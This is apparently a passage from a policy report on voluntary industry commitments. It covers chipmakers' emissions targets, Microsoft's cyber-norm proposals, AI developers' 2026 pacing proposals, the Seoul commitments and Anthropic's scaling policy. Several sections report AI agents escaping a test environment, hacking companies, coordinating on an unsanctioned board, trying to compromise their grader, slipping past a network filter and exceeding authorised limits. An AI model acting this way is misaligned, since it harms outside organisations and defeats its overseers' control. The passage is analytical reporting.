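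A target for emissions per unit of output allows total emissions to grow. Even if the rate falls by 30 per cent, total emissions rise once output has grown by more than 43 per cent. In 2017, the Council reported that its members' emissions rate was 21.6 per cent lower than in 2010, but their total emissions were 3.9 per cent higher. Those figures imply that they were processing about a third more silicon.

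The industry then missed even the expected rate. I-Connect007's *Global Semiconductor Industry Meets to Discuss Challenges and Ambitions Beyond the Pandemic* (2021) reported a reduction of 22.9 per cent by 2020. In 2018 the Council had attributed slow progress to more complex chips, which sometimes need additional gases, and to changes in how companies measured and reported emissions.

There was a reasonable argument for the change, based on cost. Japan had many factories from the 1990s, built before PFCs were a concern. Some had no room for the equipment that destroys the gases, or had roofs too weak to hold it. Industry sources told Wakabayashi that installing it cost 50,000 to 100,000 yen per tonne of carbon dioxide in factories where installation was fairly easy, and at least five to ten times as much in the factories that still lacked it. Another round of cuts in total emissions would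 have been most expensive for the country that had already cut the most. A rule for new factories requires cuts where they are cheapest. But the Council did not combine that rule with a limit on total emissions, though it could have.

AI companies could make the same choice. A developer might promise to reduce the number of dangerous answers its models give per million requests. It could keep that promise while the total number of dangerous answers rises because many more people use the models.

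The Council's target for 2030 uses yet another measure, a "reduction rate" of 85 per cent, up from 82.6 per cent in 2022. The statement by the World Semiconductor Council (2026) does not define the term. If it means the share of potential emissions that factories prevent, the share released would fall from 17.4 to 15 per cent, and total emissions would still rise if potential emissions grew by more than 16 per cent between 2022 and 2030. That is a modest target for an industry whose sales grew by 26 per cent in 2025 alone, though sales are only a rough guide to gas use. By contrast, the Semiconductor Climate Consortium, a separate industry group run by the trade association SEMI, has a non-binding aspiration to cut its members' direct greenhouse gas emissions by 43 per cent between 2019 and 2030.

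The Council has also softened its language about reporting. The World Semiconductor Council (2025) said it "will periodically publish" progress towards the 2030 goal, but a year later it said only that it "aims to share" this progress.

### Bringing in China

The Chinese industry association joined the Council in June 2006 without accepting a target. China had about 7 per cent of world capacity in 2005, but its industry was growing quickly. Bartos, who worked for the EPA, and his co-authors modelled how emissions could change by 2020. The founding associations would emit 4.3 million tonnes of carbon equivalent if they held their emissions at 10 per cent below the 1995 level. China would emit between 6.8 and 15 million tonnes if its factories did nothing to reduce emissions, depending on how fast the industry grew.

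The emissions allowed under a promise to cut 10 per cent would have depended heavily on the baseline year. In the middle growth scenario, a 10 per cent cut from the 2005 level would have limited Chinese emissions to 0.9 million tonnes in 2020, 91 per cent less than they would otherwise have been. The same cut from the 2012 level would have allowed 3.9 million tonnes. The Chinese association therefore had good reason to wait, and in May 2007 the Council reported that the association was still working out its baseline and when it could feasibly take part.

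The 2011 agreement made this negotiation unnecessary by setting one rate for the whole Council, with no national baselines. The Chinese association took part from the start. New factories in China came under the same best practices as new factories in Japan or the United States, and no member's existing factories came under a common rule. The change that spared Japan's old factories probably also made it easier for China to join, since the Chinese industry could keep expanding.

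By 2017 the six associations, including China's, reported combined emissions of 3.97 million tonnes of carbon equivalent. This is far below what the model suggests they would have been if Chinese factories had done nothing. The agreement probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because the model assumed the high emissions per chip layer typical of the late 1990s, and newer machines emit less whether or not their buyers have agreed to cut emissions.

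Producers outside the Council remained a problem. Bartos and colleagues projected that they would emit 11 million tonnes in 2020 in the middle scenario. If China controlled its emissions, that would be more than twice the members' combined total. The 2011 agreement extended the reporting and best practices to factories that member companies ran in other countries, so members had less to gain by moving production there. But it did not cover companies outside the six associations, and unlike the Montreal Protocol and the Kimberley Process, it had no trade restrictions to discourage staying out.

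### Why the companies complied

Chipmakers could comply without making fewer or worse chips by using less gas, switching to a less damaging gas, or destroying what was left over. By 2007 the available methods could prevent more than 95 per cent of emissions in a modern factory. Semiconductor Digest's *Etch abatement needed to meet WSC goals* notes that companies met the first target mainly by dealing with the gases from chemical vapour deposition, where they had used PFCs to clean the chambers. Emissions from etching were harder to cut, and companies dealt with them later.

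Shared suppliers helped to spread these methods. The industry wrote its target into its technology roadmap, a fifteen-year forecast of manufacturing needs, and the EPA expected this to shape the market for equipment that reduces emissions. Toolmakers then built cleaner methods into their standard machines, so a new chipmaker could get much of the benefit by buying up-to-date equipment, even if it didn't know about the Council. Frontier AI developers also share suppliers, especially of chips, but a model's safety depends heavily on how its developer trains and tests it, which a supplier can't build into a chip.

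The controls still cost money and, unlike saving electricity, brought the companies little in return. Wakabayashi argues that no country could have kept them up alone in such a competitive industry, so it mattered that rivals moved together. Her interviewees, who worked for companies in the industry, said Japanese companies had regarded the expense as ordinary pollution control. They may have been flattering their employers, but those companies did spend the money. The Japanese government paid between a third and two-thirds of the cost of approved projects and budgeted 7 billion yen for this between 2004 and 2010.

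The agreement also helped the industry avoid regulation. The European Union restricted fluorinated gases in refrigeration and car air conditioning but not in chip factories, and Wakabayashi thinks the voluntary programme was probably the reason. In 2021, while the EU was reviewing its rules, the European chip association announced that its members had cut their total PFC emissions by 42 per cent since 2010 (Electronic Specifier, *European fluorinated greenhouse gas emissions cut by 42%*, 2021). This fits Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, in which companies restrain themselves to prevent stricter rules.

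The public got real reductions in return, at least in the first decade. Since then the Council has asked less of its members but still asks governments for leniency. In its 2026 statement, the Council recommends that governments exempt the industry's use of hydrofluorocarbons, the gases that replaced many CFCs, from the cuts that countries agreed to in a later amendment to the Montreal Protocol.

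## Companies that propose norms: Microsoft on cyber conflict, AI developers on slowing down

The chipmakers' target applied only to their own industry. Other companies have proposed norms for governments, or for rivals that had not asked for them. In 2017, Microsoft called for a treaty against cyberattacks by states. In 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic called on AI developers to slow down.

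### Microsoft and the Digital Geneva Convention

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a security conference in San Francisco that the world needed a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians from state hackers in peacetime. Governments would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure, to report software flaws to the maker instead of hoarding them, and to limit their cyber weapons. An independent organisation, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible. Smith also wanted technology companies to act as a neutral "Digital Switzerland" that would defend customers everywhere and refuse to help anyone carry out attacks.

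*Unpacking Cyber Norms* (Hurel and Lobato, 2018) treats Microsoft as a norm entrepreneur, a role that researchers on cyber norms had mostly reserved for states. The company had relevant expertise and had been publishing proposals on the subject for several years. It also clearly stood to benefit, because Smith's rules for governments would have made its products safer at almost no cost to the company. Three months after Smith's speech, the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals, using a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had found and kept secret until somebody leaked it.

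No government opened negotiations on the treaty. In April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies, including Facebook, Cisco, Oracle, SAP and Nokia, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord instead. They promised to protect all their customers, to help users and developers improve their security, to work together, and not to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises". Google, Apple and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese or Russian company. The accord let each company decide who counted as innocent, and it had no inspectors or penalties.

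*Big Tech Hits the Diplomatic Circuit* (Gorwa and Peez, 2020) discusses the accord as both norm entrepreneurship and policy advocacy. The two are hard to separate here because a company that sells software worldwide benefits if foreign customers believe it is independent of Washington. A sincere promise of neutrality would therefore look much like a marketing campaign.

A government then adopted part of the idea. On 12 November 2018 President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which Microsoft had worked on with French officials. (The Paris Call on AI of 2026 is a separate text.) About fifty states signed at the start, but the United States, China and Russia did not. Hundreds of companies and other organisations also signed, this time including Google. The nine voluntary principles cover attacks on infrastructure, interference in elections, theft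 of trade secrets and the spread of malicious software, which mainly concern states. Companies are supposed to keep their products secure throughout their life and not to "hack back" at attackers. The Call only encourages people to disclose software flaws, and it creates no body to investigate attacks.

The United States joined in November 2021, under a new president. By then Russian intelligence had broken into American agencies and companies, including Microsoft, through an update to software made by SolarWinds. United Nations members reaffirmed a set of voluntary cyber norms in 2021, but government experts had drafted those in 2015, before Smith's speech. The closest equivalent to the investigating agency Smith proposed is the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva, a charity that Microsoft helped to fund. It assists victims and documents attacks, but has no power to inspect anyone.

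Microsoft was less successful at securing its own products, the expensive part of what the Paris Call required of a software company. In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, found that avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email, and judged the company's security culture inadequate.

### The Hugging Face incident and the employees' letter

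In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. About 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, escaped from their closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

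A week later, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Willison (2026) later reported 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

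The signatories wanted the means to slow down in case it became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That is easier to sign than a demand to slow down now, so OpenAI could endorse the letter as a company. OpenAI said the world might "at some point in the future" need to pace AI, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

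### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should already be improving their models more slowly. One reason was his view that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that this could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control it. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar motives could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

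Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models could teach them a great deal, so an extra year or two would be worth having. He did not want to halt training. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, examine how it trains its models and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
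2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step makes the others more practical, because evaluators could confirm that each company was following an agreement. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

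He also wanted legislation, because it would cover companies unwilling to cooperate. But passing laws takes time, so he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He supported continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips while the companies slowed down.

### How rivals and governments replied

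Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities is a much weaker norm than slowing research, since a developer could still use the withheld model to build the next one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation of the plan within hours, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

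Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026. A single delay is little evidence of what Meta would do if waiting hurt it more, but Zuckerberg's position has the advantage that Meta can act on it without anyone else's agreement.

The two home states were hostile. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported. The Council gave them the sort of platform that Finnemore and Sikkink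 say a norm entrepreneur needs, but they had no vote there, while the United States and China each had a veto.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI paused some of its work before Amodei's essay. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it reported a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Agence France-Presse reported that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September.

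OpenAI paused again that month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

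Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Anthropic's next delay did not follow an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that the company was voluntarily taking first steps towards the rules he wanted in law. It had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic would wait longer if its security and alignment were still inadequate in January. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related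 work and was moving more than a hundred others. It would also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Small-scale research continued.

### Motive and conduct

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half the lead.

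*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, is sceptical. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. Its prospectus, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. The newsletter accepts that some delay occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the essay, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

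The delay probably set Anthropic back, since idle time matters in a close race and the reassigned staff would otherwise have been improving its products. But the setback was too small to show that the company would accept a large one. David Karpf makes a similar point about the September essay in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), observing that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the share sale.

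It is less clear whether the proposed rules would hurt rivals more. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could afford the regulations. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionately more, which fits Salop and Scheffman's account of raising rivals' costs. Anthropic replies that its rules should apply only to models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This threshold would exempt most start-ups until they became serious competitors.

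One of the five principles in the second essay would restrict the leading companies more than the others. Amodei wants a law that makes developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable frontier model to improve the next generation. A company that is still catching up would have no such model, so it would not have to wait. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies that obey the rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would be unlikely to ask for either.

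Open-weight developers have more reason to worry, because users can remove their models' safeguards. If the authorities can block any model whose safeguards fall short, they might block every highly capable open-weight model. Anthropic says it has never advocated banning such models, as Willison reports, but it did not sign an industry letter supporting them.

Anthropic did bind itself first, though only loosely. In June it had said it expected to slow down or pause, but only if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Its commitments on evaluators and the delay did not depend on other developers. However, the 14-day delay is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants in law, and Anthropic decides what counts as exempt safety research. The company had also weakened an earlier promise to pause when it revised its scaling policy in February.

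According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the evaluators have had less access than Amodei promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with its client. Karpf adds that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank, whereas nobody has to act on what these evaluators find. The certification of chemical plants had the same weakness.

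### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

American competition law makes Amodei's second step risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. But they treat some, such as agreements to restrict output, as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

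Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might be more lenient if the danger were a catastrophe caused by AI, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

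The risk depends on how the companies coordinate. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Felstead compares several versions:

- If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
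- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failure still restricts another's output.
- A formal agreement to pause is the most dangerous. Its commitments, notifications and penalties might make the pause work, but they also prove that the companies made an agreement.

The version that the law allows most readily is therefore the least likely to last. In the earlier example of five companies, a company that adopted the safeguard alone lost 5.

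Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a few companies with similar commercial interests write the rules under a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver.

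Some of this disagreement comes from treating safety discussions and agreements to slow down as the same kind of cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 government policy statement already lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, and that a Justice Department official invited AI developers to raise their concerns. But the policy may not cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Lehane was right if the companies only want to discuss safety, but Amodei needs legal protection if they are to limit how fast they advance. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to add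 an exemption to the defence bill.

Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Amodei's proposed waiting period could work the same way, but only if Congress enacts it.

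## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

More than two years before Amodei asked other developers to slow down, Anthropic and its main American rivals promised to stop work on any model they couldn't make safe enough. On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This was probably the first international text on AI that developers accepted in their own names. The G7 governments had written a code of conduct for developers in 2023, but companies did not sign it as they signed commitments to the White House that year, as Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Companies themselves also made no promises in the Global Digital Compact, which followed the Seoul commitments by four months.

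Four developers had already made a simpler promise at the first of these summits, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, when they agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024 three of them had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When the magazine asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

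### Who signed

Nine of the sixteen companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) described the sixteen as the world's most significant AI companies.

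Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris. MLex (2025) identified them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai. DeepSeek did not join, though it and other Chinese developers have made similar promises at home. Alibaba, which has its own models and had invested in both MiniMax and Zhipu, did not join either.

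In their own statement at the summit, twenty-seven countries and the European Union said they would try to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but China was not among them, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Zhipu had therefore accepted a norm for companies even though the Chinese government did not join the corresponding statement by governments.

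### What they promised

Each company undertook to publish a safety framework, a document about how it would handle severe risks, by the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which sets out what the framework should contain. The company has to assess the risks of its most advanced models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It has to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them and give examples. It also has to explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, and it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep them there.

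The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls rules of this form "if-then commitments": if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then put safeguards in place before releasing the model. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well.

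The Seoul text leaves the important decisions to each company. The company sets its own risk thresholds, chooses most of the tests, and may go ahead with a model if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. It can revise its approach later if it publishes its reasons. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess its risks and compliance, so it could meet this requirement by reporting that they don't. It may withhold sensitive commercial information from the public if publishing it would do disproportionate harm. The text does not provide for inspectors or penalties.

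The commitments gave governments some influence but no right to examine a model or object to its release. Under the text, companies should consider the results of their home governments' tests, take those governments' advice on thresholds, and share details with them that they can't publish, but in each case only "as appropriate". The text gives no particular role to host states, where people use the models. Even Britain, which had helped collect the signatures, was only a host state, because no signatory had its headquarters there.

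The commitments also apply only to "frontier" models, which the text defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A signatory that had fallen behind could argue that it had no frontier model and so nothing to report.

Supporters generally described the text as a first step. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic laws. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an online post from the time, called them almost the best one could hope for, but said that hardly anyone read the existing frameworks or checked whether companies followed them.

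### Who published a framework

When the summit opened in Seoul, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had something like a safety framework. Soon after the Paris deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven published frameworks from the twenty signatories, including a draft from xAI. Seven companies had published nothing similar: 01.ai, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.ai had signed only three days before the deadline, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. Ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework.

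Nvidia published one later in 2025, but by December no other signatory had followed, according to an updated version of METR's list.

| Home state | Signatories | Published a framework by December 2025 | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection |
| China | 3 | – | 01.ai, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| South Korea | 2 | Naver | Samsung |
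| United Arab Emirates | 2 | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | Cohere | – |
| France | 1 | – | Mistral |

Nine of the eleven American companies had kept this part of the promise, but only three of the nine companies from other countries had. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but adds that the problem was not unique to Chinese companies.

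The deadline seems to have had some effect. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025. Some would probably have written one anyway because laws were coming. Both the European Union's code for AI developers and a Californian law, SB 53, now refer to such frameworks. But the laws can't explain why so many companies published in the weeks around the Paris summit. Publishing a framework was also very little burden for the companies, since they chose its contents.

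The Midas Project, a campaign group, read the documents more strictly. On 19 February 2025 it concluded that most of the original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise, according to a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta had published a framework and xAI a draft, so the group was evidently judging the documents' content as well as whether they existed.

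### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and eleven covered protecting model weights from theft. But only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine stated conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Six companies had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So on a strict reading, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had written the promise "not to develop or deploy" into their own rules.

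Some leading companies have adopted similar thresholds. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all require stronger safeguards once a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon. No government dictated this threshold, and it is the best sign in the frameworks that developers are coming to share a norm as well as a format.

Cohere understood the promise differently. In the company's statement for the Seoul summit, chief executive Aidan Gomez listed misinformation, data security, bias and human oversight as pressing concerns, and urged companies to focus on the risks most likely to cause problems. Accordingly, Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, and sets no threshold for catastrophic capabilities. Gomez's priorities are defensible, but the Seoul commitments were about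 severe risks, and Cohere could sign them without changing its priorities.

The most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its peers would have scored 54 per cent. Many of the stronger promises therefore already existed somewhere in the industry, and not always at the largest companies. G42, for example, was the only company to establish a dedicated risk committee of managers, and it promised annual external audits.

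No company scored as high as 25 per cent for defining how much risk was tolerable. Companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them, and hedged serious steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors. Meta's thresholds, for example, depend on whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which may no longer be true if a rival has already released a model that enables the same attack. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let standards weaken across the industry.

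The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their rules. The assessment also covers only documents, so a company might be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. Even so, Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't use such vague frameworks to predict what a company will do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its commitments. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and judges voluntary commitments by frontier developers to have the weakest design. He includes them anyway because they are what governs the most capable systems.

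### The White House commitments

No study of comparable depth has examined whether companies kept their Seoul commitments. The closest evidence concerns the commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They cover eight subjects, from testing models for dangerous behaviour to labelling AI-generated images. The Seoul text repeats all eight, in the same order, as "best practices" that its signatories promise to implement. Ten companies made both sets of commitments.

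Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They searched for documents in which each of the sixteen companies showed what it had done by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had had only five months. The ten companies that also signed at Seoul averaged 63 per cent, and the other six about 37 per cent.

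Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average was 17 per cent if Palantir scored zero, as in the study's text, or 23 per cent if it received full marks, as in the study's table. Ten other companies scored zero. The next lowest average, 34 per cent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, even though such rewards work only if people know about them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had agreed to share non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but it overstates the companies' performance because half of them made no such products and mostly received the points automatically.

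A low score may mean only that a company published little. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to document what they did, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A company could also earn a point despite gaps in its protections. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The study also cannot establish that the commitments changed anything, since a company could score well for things it was already doing.

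The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 41 per cent. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what companies chose to publish, whereas King and Lenox had official emissions reports for members and non-members of the chemical association. Large developers with policy departments publish more, so the members' higher scores may reflect better documentation as much as better behaviour.

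### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic wrote the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

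On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains that promise. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a Semafor article from that month, reported that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) said in the announcement that it was keeping what had worked and adding measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy relies on regular risk reports, published safety plans and some external review.

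According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem. The risk of a catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, and a company that stops alone falls behind while the others carry on. The first version had also assumed that governments would recognise the danger as models improved and help deal with it. AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review* explains that some safeguards, such as those against state-backed hackers, might be beyond any single company. Version 3.0 reflects Anthropic's view of how well the first version's assumptions had held up.

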